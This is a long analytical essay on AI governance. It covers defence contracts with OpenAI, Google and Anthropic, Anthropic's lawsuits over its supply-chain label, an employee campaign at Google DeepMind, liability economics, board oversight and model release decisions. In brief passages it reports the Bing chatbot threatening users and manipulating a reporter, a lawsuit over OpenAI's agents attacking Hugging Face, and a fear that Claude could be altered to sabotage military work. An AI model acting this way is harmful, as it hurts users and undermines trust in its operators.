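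Altman soon conceded that the deal looked "opportunistic and sloppy", Chatham House reported, and set out to amend it. The amended text bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the models for domestic surveillance of Americans. The word "intentionally" leaves room for information the military gathers about Americans while looking for something else. OpenAI also said that it would run the models in its own cloud, keep its safety filters and involve staff with security clearances.

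Google has not published its contract. The best public description is a report by The Information, a technology news site, based on a single anonymous source. According to tokenfeed's summary of that report, *google gives the pentagon its ai with a polite note attached*, the Pentagon may use Google's AI for any lawful government purpose. The contract includes language against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google can't enforce it, and the contract gives the company no right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. The Information also reported that Google must help adjust its safety filters when the government asks.

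If the anonymous source is right, Google's terms are weaker than OpenAI's on nearly every point. OpenAI could at least accuse the Pentagon of breaking a promise and end the contract, while Google would have only a statement of what the Pentagon should do.

Even the bans that Anthropic defended depended on the customer keeping its promise. The company could not see what the military asked Claude or technically prevent a forbidden use. Claude's military version recorded risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to them. So a binding clause mostly helps when someone leaks a violation or the customer admits it. OpenAI may be better able to notice a violation if its cleared staff see as much as the company suggests.

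### Anthropic's two lawsuits

On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth ordered the supply-chain label and told companies that do business with the military to end all commercial activity with Anthropic. Amazon and Google are military contractors that also supply Anthropic's computing power, so the order could have shut Anthropic down if applied literally.

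Anthropic sued on 9 March in two courts because the government was relying on two statutes. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures within weeks and ruled them unlawful on 27 August. She found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it and had no real reason to expect sabotage. Hegseth's formal letter was dated 3 March, and the next day his negotiator, Emil Michael, wrote to Amodei that "we are very close here". The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, the government's appeal against Lin's earlier order was still open in October, and no other American company had ever received the label.

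The other court, a federal appeals court in Washington, disagreed, ruling 2–1 on 25 September that the Pentagon had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to stop it from performing national-security work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). The Pentagon can therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work. Lin's ruling still protects Anthropic from the wider ban, which covered civilian agencies and contractors' unrelated business.

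On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. By 20 November, the court had not yet decided. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon's side has serious concerns about relying on Anthropic. They are a reason to buy from someone else, which Lin said the Pentagon was free to do, but they don't justify trying to cut Anthropic off from companies that have nothing to do with the military. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a think tank aligned with Trump, complains that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a military faces when a vital supplier reserves control over lawful uses. Michael said in a sworn declaration that Anthropic's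 leaders had told him the military would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits, which no commander would want to do.

Until the courts settle the matter, every developer has to assume that it could lose more than the contract if it refuses the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic told the court that the measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars.

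### The campaign inside Google

While Anthropic was fighting its ban, Alex Turner, a research scientist working on AI alignment at Google DeepMind, was trying to stop Google from accepting the same clause. He describes his campaign, which lasted from February to April, in *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*. Turner guessed that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary engineers resigned but might care a great deal if one star did, so he concentrated on Jeff Dean, then Google's chief scientist.

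In late February, Turner and some friends collected about 250 signatures in a day or two on a petition asking Dean to act, and The New York Times reported on it. Dean looked like a good choice because in 2018 he, Hassabis and DeepMind had signed a public pledge not to take part in or support the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons. On 9 March Dean joined other employees of Google and OpenAI in signing a court brief that supported Anthropic. Turner says he recruited Dean and eight of the 18 signatories from DeepMind.

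The brief mainly affected the Pentagon. The New York Times reported on 18 March that some Pentagon officials hesitated to rely on Google. They remembered the staff protests against Project Maven, and the employees' signatures on the brief made them worry that Google might back out again. The employees had made Google a less attractive supplier, which may have delayed the deal.

Turner had meanwhile used his holiday to write a 25-page proposal with contract language and a plan for a review body. He took it to a lunch with Dean on 17 March and suggested that Dean lead the body. Dean did not take up the idea, and Turner has kept the rest of the conversation private. On 1 April he sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. By Turner's account, they didn't answer until he reminded them, and one then referred him to more junior colleagues, who liked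 the proposal but told him a reply would take months. He offered to fly from San Francisco to London to answer questions, and again heard nothing.

Shortly before the deal, employees sent Pichai a letter asking him to refuse classified AI work. Some press reports counted more than 580 signatures, and Turner puts the number above 600. Both figures almost certainly refer to the same letter at different times, since people were still signing when the news came out. The earlier petition to Dean was separate and made a narrower request.

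The Information reported the deal on 27 April. Turner learned of it from a group chat at 11:45 that night, and he says Google never announced it internally. He left on 9 June without another job. He knows of one other person who resigned over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a director in charge of Android security. Mayrhofer said management had "lost its moral compass".

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 DeepMind employees in London wanted to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because Google had dropped its ban on weapons work. After the Pentagon deal, organisers asked Google to recognise that union and another, Unite. They wanted an independent ethics body and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds. British law can force an employer to recognise a union that has enough support, but it then requires bargaining only over pay, hours and holidays,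 so Google could recognise the unions and still decline to discuss the Pentagon deal.

Turner is the only source for several parts of this story, including Hassabis's reply, the policy staff's silence, the assurances he says senior managers gave him in March that Google would not sign, and the praise his proposal received from legal experts he doesn't name. He had a cause to promote, but he also published details unflattering to himself, such as how little his plan achieved. Other sources corroborate the petition, the court brief, the Pentagon's hesitation and the deal.

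Turner's judgement of Dean is less well supported. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign, but Pichai could have heard such a threat and signed anyway. Dean left Google in August, but nobody has shown that he left because of the Pentagon deal.

### A review body that managers can overrule

Turner's proposed body would have advised Google on contracts for its AI. The chief scientist would have appointed its members and could have protected it in its first months. Its main rules were:

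- seven seats, two of them for the cloud business, which sells the contracts;
- members step aside only from decisions on their own deals;
- a review can delay a contract by ten days at most;
- the advice goes privately to the chief scientist and Pichai, but a yearly report tells all AI staff whenever they override it;
- Google must give notice before dissolving the body, and disclose any violations it has found that remain unresolved.

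Google's cloud executives could have accepted most of this, because ten days is short for a contract that takes months to negotiate, and Pichai could have ignored every recommendation. Turner included a right to appeal to Alphabet's board but expected Google to negotiate its removal. He wanted the body to make bad deals more awkward and visible, and didn't claim it would prevent them.

Turner argues that even this weak structure is better than relying on a trusted executive, the approach Hassabis came to prefer. Turner points out that an executive faces the same pressure as a board in a crisis but has worse incentives, since he owns shares, works beside the people he would have to oppose and wants to think well of his company. Outsiders also cannot tell whether he objected. Hassabis held such a position during the Pentagon negotiations, yet the reported contract has no binding limits. Andreas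 Kirsch, then still a research scientist at DeepMind, independently reached the same conclusion in his essay *Trust is not Governance*.

Turner and Kirsch are right about visibility. Hassabis may have won concessions on the Pentagon deal that outsiders can't see, but they can't put much trust in an arrangement that produces the same public result whether its overseer fights or stays silent. The yearly report would have fixed that with almost no burden on Google.

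The proposal was weaker on the other conditions for oversight. The body would have had information and a little time, but no authority. Every member would have worked for Google, so it would have been less independent than the 3-3-3 board that DeepMind's founders once sought. It also depended at the start on Dean, who turned out not to want the job and left the company within five months of the lunch. Pichai could then have given the power to fill the seats to a less sympathetic successor.

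A harder problem with reviewing individual contracts is that reviewers can't object to a project they never hear about. Google had earlier stopped bidding for a Pentagon drone contract, apparently after an ethics review, so its reviewers could still turn down work when they knew its purpose. But under a general contract for "any lawful use", the Pentagon doesn't have to tell Google if it plans to use Gemini to choose targets. Turner's body would have had to raise its objections before Google signed, because it would have learned very little afterwards.

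### Why did only Anthropic refuse?

Ownership, the simplest explanation, doesn't fit very well. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX all signed, as critics of platform companies would predict, but OpenAI signed too, despite its nonprofit parent. OpenAI accepted within hours, while Anthropic, the other independent developer, refused (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). With so few companies, a different decision at OpenAI or Google alone would have changed the pattern.

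Platform companies also helped Anthropic. Microsoft filed a brief on Anthropic's side, which was a risk for a company with so many government customers. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from CCIA, a trade association whose members include Amazon and Google, criticised the September ruling for creating uncertainty for contractors. These companies have an interest in stopping the government from blacklisting suppliers, so their support is poor evidence that they shared Anthropic's limits. It does show that a large corporation can oppose the Pentagon in court while selling to it.

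Other government business probably mattered more than ownership itself. Google, Microsoft and Amazon sell cloud services across the federal government, so a dispute over one AI contract could have spread to many others. Google was also fighting the Justice Department in two antitrust cases, in which federal judges had ruled that it held illegal monopolies in online search and advertising technology. Turner had listed this exposure in a memo predicting that Google would give in. But no document or witness connects the antitrust cases to the Pentagon contract, and OpenAI signed without facing anything comparable.

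A platform company could have absorbed the loss of one AI contract far more easily than Anthropic could, yet Anthropic was the one that accepted the loss. This counts against the argument that having a rich parent company makes it easier for a lab to refuse. A large corporation has more money to withstand government retaliation, but it also has more businesses the government can target.

The founders' convictions explain Anthropic's refusal better than anything else on the list. Amodei had published a long essay in January calling for firm limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons, and Anthropic told the court that dropping its two bans would "erode the very purpose" for which it was founded. But conviction alone was not enough, since Hassabis and Dean had signed a pledge against autonomous weapons and neither could decide what Google signed. Amodei and Altman could both refuse because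 they ran independent companies, but only Amodei did.

Ownership therefore seems to affect whose convictions count. Inside a platform company, the researchers who care most about a limit have to persuade a chief executive with many other concerns. At an independent developer they may be in charge, but then the limit is protected only as long as they believe in it. That isn't oversight, since nobody at Anthropic had to overrule anyone. There is no evidence in the public record that the board would have stopped Amodei if he had wanted to sign.

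The Long-Term Benefit Trust probably had little to do with the refusal. Its appointees were still a minority of Anthropic's board in February, and no public account describes the trustees taking part in the decision. The company's structure may still have helped Amodei by making it hard for investors to remove him for turning down money, though there is no sign that they tried.

Anthropic's firmness with the Pentagon is also weak evidence of how it behaves under pressure from competitors. It dropped its promise to pause unilaterally in the same month that it refused Hegseth.

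## What accountability does a large corporation bring of its own?

Defenders of large corporations argue that a rich company will take care whoever runs it, because courts, shareholders, regulators and customers can make carelessness very expensive. They don't want safety to depend on anyone's beliefs in the way that Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms depended on its chief executive's belief in two limits.

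### Who can afford to be careless?

A small company sometimes has less reason to be careful than a large one, because it has less to lose. The legal economist Shavell explains this in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). A company is "judgment-proof" if it can't pay in full the damages a court might order, so it treats any damages above its assets as if they only equalled its assets. Shavell imagines an electric utility with $100 million that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions of dollars of damage, because it can't lose more than the $100 million.

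In his model, the best level of care is the x that minimises x + p(x)L, where x is the cost of care, p(x) is the chance of an accident at that level of care, and L is the loss. A company with assets A that cares only about its average outcome minimises x + p(x)A instead. If A is smaller than L, the company saves less from each extra bit of care than its potential victims do, so it spends too little on care.

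Suppose a new AI model has a 1 percent chance of causing $50 billion of harm, and a $300 million precaution would remove that chance. The precaution is worth buying because the expected harm is $500 million. A platform company worth trillions would buy it, since it expects to pay the full $500 million in damages. A developer that can lose only $20 billion expects to pay $200 million, so it would skip the precaution. A company must have at least $30 billion to lose before its expected damages equal the cost of the precaution.

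This example assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for any harm it causes. Under a negligence rule, a company pays only if it took too little care, and Shavell found that this makes the problem less severe. Suppose the precaution only cuts the risk from 1 percent to 0.2 percent. Under strict liability, a developer with $35 billion that spent $300 million on the precaution would still expect to pay $70 million in damages. The total of $370 million is more than the $350 million in damages it would expect to pay without the precaution, so it does nothing. Under negligence, the precaution frees it from all liability, so it spends $300 million to avoid an expected $350 million. But a court has to know what proper care is, and AI developers are still working that out. A careful company also doesn't pay for the harm that remains, so even a very rich one may build things that shouldn't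 exist.

Shavell's argument is a serious challenge to critics of platform ownership, because a laboratory with sincere founders but little money may have a weaker financial reason to be careful than a unit of a company whose executives barely think about AI risk.

### Subsidiaries, insurance and unpayable disasters

A parent company's wealth helps victims only if they can claim it. Owners normally lose no more than they invested, so a platform company could put its riskiest work into a subsidiary with few assets. Victims would then have to persuade a court to "pierce the corporate veil" and make the parent pay, which courts rarely do. Google would struggle to use this defence, since Google itself sells Gemini and earns nearly all of Alphabet's revenue. Microsoft and Amazon have more protection from liability for harm caused by OpenAI or Anthropic. They could lose their stakes, but victims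 couldn't normally collect from their other businesses unless those businesses had sold the model. For liability, it is therefore better for a platform company to own a laboratory outright than to hold a large share in one.

Insurance could make a small developer behave like a large one if the insurer can verify how careful the developer is. Suppose the law made the developer with $20 billion insure against the full $50 billion of harm, at a fair premium of $500 million. An insurer that could verify the $300 million precaution would cut the premium to almost nothing, so the developer would buy the precaution. An insurer that couldn't verify it would charge $500 million either way, and the developer would have no financial reason to take care because the insurer would pay for all the harm. Without the legal requirement, the developer wouldn't buy this policy, because three-fifths of the premium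 would cover losses beyond the $20 billion it has.

An insurer would find it much harder to judge whether a laboratory has properly tested a model for dangerous abilities than to inspect a sprinkler system. Shavell (2005) argues in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* that rules requiring insurance or minimum assets may shut out companies that have little money but do worthwhile work. In AI, such rules would push researchers towards the platform companies and the richest independent developers.

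No company could pay for the largest disasters. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, and removing that chance costs $100 billion. The expected harm is $200 billion, but a company worth $4 trillion can't lose more than that, so its expected loss is at most $40 billion and it skips the precaution, like the small developer in the first example. If an AI system killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue. Liability gives platform companies a good reason to prevent accidents on the scale of an oil spill, but a much weaker reason to prevent the catastrophes that frontier developers warn about.

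The largest independent developers are also no longer poor. Investors value both Anthropic and OpenAI at far more than the $30 billion in the example, but a disaster would destroy much of that value just as victims filed their claims. Alphabet's wealth is more secure, since its operations brought in $164.7 billion in cash in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). At that rate, it could cover a $50 billion judgment in less than four months. But Anthropic also had enough cash to pay that judgment, even before its listing. The developers that can't pay are now mostly small start-ups, including those that researchers start after leaving a platform company.

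Lawmakers could also weaken liability for companies of every size. California is suing OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face, but *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes shielding some developers from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of models. To qualify, developers would have to meet a heightened standard of care set by private certifiers under government supervision. The standard might prevent more harm than lawsuits do, but a certified platform company would no longer have more to lose from lawsuits over misuse than a certified start-up.

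### What directors have to watch for

Delaware law governs many companies, including Alphabet and Anthropic. Under a line of cases that began with *Caremark* in 1996, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore its warnings. If directors fail in these duties, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf in a derivative suit, and any money recovered goes to the company.

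In 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court allowed a case of this kind to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Shareholders alleged that the board had no committee or regular procedure for discussing food safety. An AI developer's directors would risk a similar suit if they never asked what its models could do.

Directors can meet this duty without being very cautious. Under the business judgment rule, courts don't second-guess a decision that informed directors made in good faith and without a conflict of interest, even if it turns out badly. A board that reads an alarming report about a model and votes to release it has probably done what the law requires. Delaware judges also enforce the duty more readily when a company breaks the law than when it takes a business risk that goes wrong. In 2009, for example, a Delaware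 judge dismissed claims that Citigroup's directors had failed to monitor the risk from subprime mortgages. The duty will therefore probably matter most where a statute already regulates the model.

Directors rarely pay out of their own pockets for failures of oversight. Facebook's investors sued over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained users' data without their consent. They sought $8 billion from Zuckerberg and ten other current and former directors and officers, according to KSL's *Zuckerberg, Meta directors agree to $190M settlement of shareholder privacy case*. Bloomberg Law's *Meta’s $190 Million Settlement Gets Approval* (2026) notes that this was the first *Caremark* case, a suit over directors' failure of oversight, to reach trial in the 29 years since the original ruling. The parties settled after one day of testimony, before Zuckerberg had to appear. The $190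 million settlement was about 2 percent of the claim, and the directors' insurance covered it, according to Outlook Business' *Meta Directors, Including Mark Zuckerberg, Agree to $190 Mn Settlement*. The deal also required stronger privacy oversight and protection for whistleblowers, which may matter more than the money.

Another derivative suit produced a bigger change at Alphabet. In 2021 two American pension funds used their right under Delaware law to demand records of how the board had overseen antitrust risk. They then sued, alleging that directors had ignored warnings for more than a decade. According to Scott+Scott's *Co-Lead Plaintiffs’ Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025), which gives the funds' side, Alphabet agreed to create a Risk and Compliance Committee of its board, to which its most senior compliance officials would report directly, and to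 spend $500 million on compliance within ten years.

Alphabet's lawyer told Judge Rita Lin that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and a bigger fight than the money, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reports that Lin's court kept the power to enforce the settlement. Two pension funds thus won an enforceable change to Alphabet's board, something DeepMind's founders failed to win in seven years of negotiation.

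But the committee oversees legal, regulatory and antitrust risk. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon falls within its remit only if releasing the model might break a law or prompt a regulator to act. The suit's central allegation was that insiders had captured the board, and Lin noted that the committee did not directly address this. All three of the committee's members also sit on the audit committee.

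Alphabet was promising to spend an average of $50 million a year over ten years, less than the $78 million it had spent on its central compliance programme in 2024. Before Lin had the 2024 figure, she compared such a promise to guaranteeing her teenage son an allowance of $15 when he already got $20. The lawyer replied that he expected Alphabet to spend the money in much less than ten years. Future plaintiffs may find it harder to build a case, because in March 2025 Delaware narrowed the records that shareholders can demand.

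### How shareholders voted on AI

At Alphabet's annual meeting in June 2026, shareholders put forward ten proposals, four explicitly about AI. The board opposed all ten, and they all failed. Alphabet's Class B shares, which insiders hold, carry ten votes each and make up 6.9 percent of the shares but 58.9 percent of the votes. Page and Brin alone have 52.7 percent of the votes. *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* also estimates how the other shareholders voted, by assuming that every Class B vote supported the board.

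| Proposal | Votes in favour | Estimate without Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Give every share one vote | 31.1% | 95.9% |
| Report on oversight of data used to train AI | 12.2% | 37.6% |
| Report on AI-generated misinformation | 9.3% | 28.6% |
| Add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter | 3.7% | 11.5% |
| Report on water use and AI development | 1.5% | 4.6% |

Super-voting shares let the founders reject equal voting rights, which nearly every other shareholder wanted. But they don't explain the defeat of the audit committee proposal, the one closest to safety oversight. Its supporters argued that it would assure shareholders that the board was watching the material risks of AI, according to PRI's *Formal Oversight of AI Development and Deployment at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, an entry in an investor network's database. Alphabet replied that it already had the new Risk and Compliance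 Committee. Some investors may have accepted that answer, and others may not study votes they can't win. Still, the founders don't seem to be overruling a large group of shareholders who want more caution.

The founders' votes matter more after a shareholder protest vote. At a company with dispersed shareholders, directors who ignore a large minority may lose their seats, but at Alphabet and Meta the founders decide whether directors keep theirs.

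At Microsoft, where no founder can outvote the other shareholders, a 2025 proposal on whether customers such as armed forces were using its AI and cloud services to violate human rights won over 26 percent support. That was well short of a majority, but more than double the support for any AI proposal at Alphabet in 2026. Microsoft shareholders will vote on a similar proposal on 8 December 2026, according to Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026).

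Shareholders may soon find it harder to bring proposals to a vote. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American markets regulator, has proposed rescinding the rule that requires companies to put eligible shareholder proposals on the ballot (Mr. CorpGov, 2026, *Shareholder Proposals Concerning... Shareholder Proposals*). Microsoft has agreed to preserve shareholders' proposal rights through 2027, according to *Microsoft to preserve shareholder proposal rights through 2027* (Holloway, 2026).

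### Disclosure, regulators and reputation

Listed companies must tell investors about material risks (those a reasonable investor would consider important), and investors can sue over misleading statements. *Shareholders say Microsoft's AI story doesn't match reality as Azure's growth plateaus* (Okemwa, 2026) describes a suit accusing Microsoft of making overly optimistic claims about its Copilot assistant and its partnership with OpenAI. The plaintiffs' complaint is financial, and securities law would force Microsoft to reveal a safety problem only if the problem could also hurt its investors.

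A platform company's size weakens this protection. Suppose a dangerous flaw in a model costs its developer $1 billion. That is about 0.25 percent of Alphabet's 2025 revenue, so Alphabet's lawyers could reasonably decide that investors don't need to hear about it. For Anthropic, the same loss would be about 1.5 percent of annualized revenue as of the third quarter of 2026, and it would concern the company's only major product. Selling a laboratory to a platform company can therefore reduce what the public learns about the laboratory. Defenders of platform ownership usually compare a listed corporation with a private start-up, and they are right that the corporation discloses more than the start-up.

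Large corporations also deal more with regulators, and some of those dealings end in binding promises. In a 2012 consent order with the Federal Trade Commission, Facebook agreed to get users' permission before sharing their data. The agency later found that Facebook had broken the order and fined it $5 billion in 2019, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Board Resolves Investors’ Privacy Claims for $190 Million* (2025). A consent order has a date, public terms and an agency that can punish a breach, all of which Google's 2014 promise to DeepMind lacked. But it may take years to work, and Facebook's covered privacy, not catastrophic AI risk. The closest equivalent for that risk is the set of safety commitments that two attorneys general obtained in 2025 from OpenAI, which is an independent developer rather than a large platform company.

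Protecting a famous name gives executives another reason to be careful. When Google's chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration in February 2023, Alphabet lost about $100 billion of market value. Few start-ups have that much to lose. But the investors who sold were probably worried that Google was losing to Microsoft, and a company can calm that worry by moving faster. Google opened Bard to the public the next month, although some of its reviewers had concluded that it wasn't ready. Mistakes that people can see and understand damage a company's reputation, but a model's hidden ability to help with a cyberattack may not do so until someone uses it.

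### Auditors who report to the board

Large corporations also employ people to check whether their safeguards work. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, explains the "three lines" model, which most listed companies use and which is especially popular in finance:

- The first line does the work and is responsible for its risks. At an AI developer, it includes the teams that build and release models.
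- The second line gives the first expert help and challenges its decisions, as safety and compliance staff do.
- The third line is internal audit, which checks whether the company's way of managing risk works. It reports to the board, usually through the audit committee, so managers can't edit its findings.

Suppose a safety team tells the directors that a model can't help anyone make a biological weapon. Internal auditors would ask which abilities the team didn't test, whether the people running the tests had also built the model, and whether anyone had played down a worrying result. They would then tell the directors how much to trust the team's report. Directors work part-time, and without auditors they depend on executives, who may tell them what they want to hear. OpenAI's directors said in 2023 that this had happened to them, though Schuett thinks it is hard to know what auditors would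 have changed.

He would also have auditors check whether a developer follows its own safety framework, because a pause is so expensive that everyone involved has a reason to find the safeguards adequate. Staff could take concerns to the auditors without going through their managers or leaking secrets.

Schuett admits that researchers may find auditors annoying and bureaucratic, and that an audit could delay a release by weeks or months, though he thinks society might benefit from the delay. He also acknowledges that senior managers often find informal ways to influence formally independent auditors, and that few people know both auditing and frontier AI. For these reasons he wants outside auditors as well, and eventually regulation. Internal audit gives the board better information but has no authority over a release, so the directors still have to act on what they learn.

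When Schuett was writing, he saw no public sign that OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic had an internal audit function for AI. Alphabet's audit committee met 13 times in 2025, but internal auditors have traditionally concentrated on finance. Platform companies have mostly not used this advantage. Alphabet could, for example, have its auditors check whether the 90 safety testers it moved out of DeepMind in September 2026 still have the access their manager promised. The shareholder proposal that got 3.7 percent of the vote would have given the audit committee a clear duty to ask such questions.

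### What an independent developer gains by listing

Anthropic acquired some of these mechanisms when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, and OpenAI would too if it went public. Regular disclosure is probably the most useful. Frontier models are nearly all of Anthropic's business, so it will find it harder than Alphabet to argue that a serious safety problem is immaterial. Anthropic has already disclosed more in its listing documents about who can overrule its trustees than it had published before. It also needs an audit committee of independent directors, because the exemption for controlled companies doesn't cover that committee. Stock market rules require the committee to oversee the accounts but not model safety, which Anthropic would have to choose to add.

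Anthropic's directors already had *Caremark* duties, because those apply to private companies too. But the listing made it much easier to sue over the company's public benefit duty. Delaware normally requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2 percent of a public benefit corporation, which would be $30 billion of stock at Anthropic's listing price. For a listed company, $2 million of stock is enough. Shareholders with that much could now ask a judge whether the directors had weighed the public's interests at all before releasing a model. The judge would defer to almost any informed and disinterested decision, but the directors would need to show that they had made one. Alphabet's shareholders can't bring such a claim, because Alphabet is not a public benefit corporation.

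Outside investors gained little voting power, but the listing put new pressure on Anthropic's employees. They can now see their shares fall on the day the company delays a model, and they may be able to help the founders overrule the trustees.

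## How do the two kinds of company decide when to release a model?

Delaying a model by a month hurts an independent developer much more than a platform company. Search advertising brought Google about $162 billion in 2022, and Google didn't need a chatbot to keep earning it. Micah Hill-Smith, who runs the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, told Nolan that winning on model quality is "pretty existential" for OpenAI and Anthropic, while Google could do very well in AI without the best model.

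Anthropic told potential investors in 2023 that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch. A company that believes this will find it hard to skip a generation of models, even if its founders are careful.

### When caution becomes expensive

Suppose another month of testing would cut the chance of a serious public failure from 5 percent to 2 percent, but the company would give up $50 million in earnings from the model. Such a failure might cost a platform company $20 billion in lost customers and market value, so waiting would save it an expected $600 million, and it should wait. A young developer worth $1 billion has at most that much to lose, so waiting would save it an expected $30 million at most, and it should release.

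Now suppose a rival's chatbot draws people away from the platform company's search engine, and each month without a competing product costs the company $1 billion. The company should now release its model as well, although the model is no safer and the company has the same owners and reviewers as before. Platform ownership therefore encourages caution mostly about products that the company doesn't need yet. The example also leaves out any harm to the public that the company never pays for, so even when the company waits, it is mainly protecting itself.

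### Google waited and OpenAI didn't

Google had a working chatbot nearly three years before ChatGPT. Two of its engineers, Daniel De Freitas and Noam Shazeer, helped build the system that became LaMDA and wanted the public to try it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that executives refused several times, at least once because the chatbot didn't meet Google's standards for safety and fairness. This is one of the clearest cases of a platform company's managers stopping a release that its researchers wanted, and it supports the argument for platform ownership. But Google also had a commercial reason to hesitate, since a chatbot's direct answer leaves less room for advertisements than a page of links.

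De Freitas and Shazeer left Google in 2021 and founded Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters and became popular with teenagers. In August 2024 Google agreed to pay a reported $2.7 billion to license the start-up's technology and rehire the two engineers. Two months later a mother sued both companies, alleging that a Character.AI chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's suicide, and they have since settled. Google had kept its own chatbot off the market out of caution, but it couldn't stop the engineers from building another one at a company with fewer reviewers.

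OpenAI moved much faster. According to the New York Times, its executives worried in mid-November 2022 that a rival would release a chatbot first, and told staff to prepare one from an older model. OpenAI released ChatGPT about two weeks later. It took longer with its stronger model, GPT-4, which it had finished training in August 2022 and kept testing until March 2023.

Anthropic trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of selling it. The company said it didn't want to speed up AI progress, and that it began offering Claude to customers once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Two independent developers had made opposite choices in the same year. Anthropic could easily wait because it had just raised $580 million and had no customers yet. It released Claude in March 2023, less than four months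 after ChatGPT.

After ChatGPT came out, Google began to see waiting as riskier than releasing a chatbot. In December 2022, Pichai and Dean told staff that Google had to be more careful than a small start-up because people trusted its answers. But Nolan recounts that managers also declared a "code red" that month because they feared for the core search business. In January the New York Times reported that Google planned a "green lane" to speed up its ethics reviews and would "recalibrate" how much risk it was willing to take. The company opened Bard to the public in March. Its attitude to releasing a chatbot had nearly reversed in those four months, although its ownership hadn't changed.

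### Microsoft's Bing and the joint safety board

Microsoft had far less search business to lose than Google. It told investors in February 2023 that each percentage point of the search advertising market was worth $2 billion in annual revenue, and Bing had only a few points. On 7 February it launched a Bing chatbot built on GPT-4, and Nadella said he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google "dance".

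Within days the chatbot had threatened some users and told a New York Times reporter that it loved him and that he should leave his wife. On 17 February Microsoft limited people to five questions per conversation and 50 per day, saying that very long chats could confuse the model. It began raising the limits a few days later. Microsoft could have set such a simple cap before the launch.

Microsoft already belonged to a body that should have looked for this kind of trouble. It said in 2023 that it and OpenAI had set up the processes of a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021. The board had to review any model that passed agreed capability thresholds before its first release or before either company put it into a product. The design was promising because people from one company could question the other's plans.

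But Microsoft tested GPT-4 on the public in India in 2022 before the joint board had approved it. An April 2026 New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, found that the users didn't know what they were talking to and that OpenAI had advised against the test. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had described the test to the New York Times in 2024. Microsoft first denied using GPT-4, then acknowledged that Bing had mixed in results from an early version and that the board had not reviewed the tests beforehand, though it approved them later.

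OpenAI's directors didn't know about the test either. Altman biographer Keach Hagey reported that one director learned of the test from an employee in a hallway, after a six-hour board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations, according to Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

The episode supports critics of platform ownership more strongly than most of the evidence on releases. A platform company in a hurry bypassed a review it shared with an independent developer, apparently against that developer's advice. Microsoft could do this because it ran the model on its own computers, so in practice it didn't need anyone's permission. The joint board had formal authority but no way to enforce it. It also seems to have given little weight to what the tests revealed. In November 2022, more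 than two months before the launch, a user complained on Microsoft's support forum that a test version of the chatbot was rude.

### Safety reports that came late

By 2025 most frontier developers had promised to publish the results of their safety tests. Several then released important models and published few or no results.

| Developer | Model and release date | What it published |
|---|---|---|
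| OpenAI | Deep Research, 2 February 2025 | System card about three weeks later |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 25 March 2025 | Six-page model card about three weeks later |
| Meta | Llama 4, 5 April 2025 | Model card at release, with few results from safety tests |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1, 14 April 2025 | No system card |
| xAI | Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | Model card about six weeks later |

Kevin Bankston, an adviser at the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, called Google's documentation "meager" and saw it as a sign of a race to the bottom. Google had described Gemini 2.5 Pro as experimental, although anyone could use it. OpenAI said that GPT-4.1 wasn't a frontier model, so it didn't need a separate system card. In both cases, the company's duty to report depended on a label it had chosen itself.

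A late report matters less if the tests were thorough and early, but OpenAI was also shortening its tests. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company's staff and outside testers were getting days to examine new models, compared with several months for GPT-4. One GPT-4 tester said that some of the model's dangerous abilities were discovered only two months into testing.

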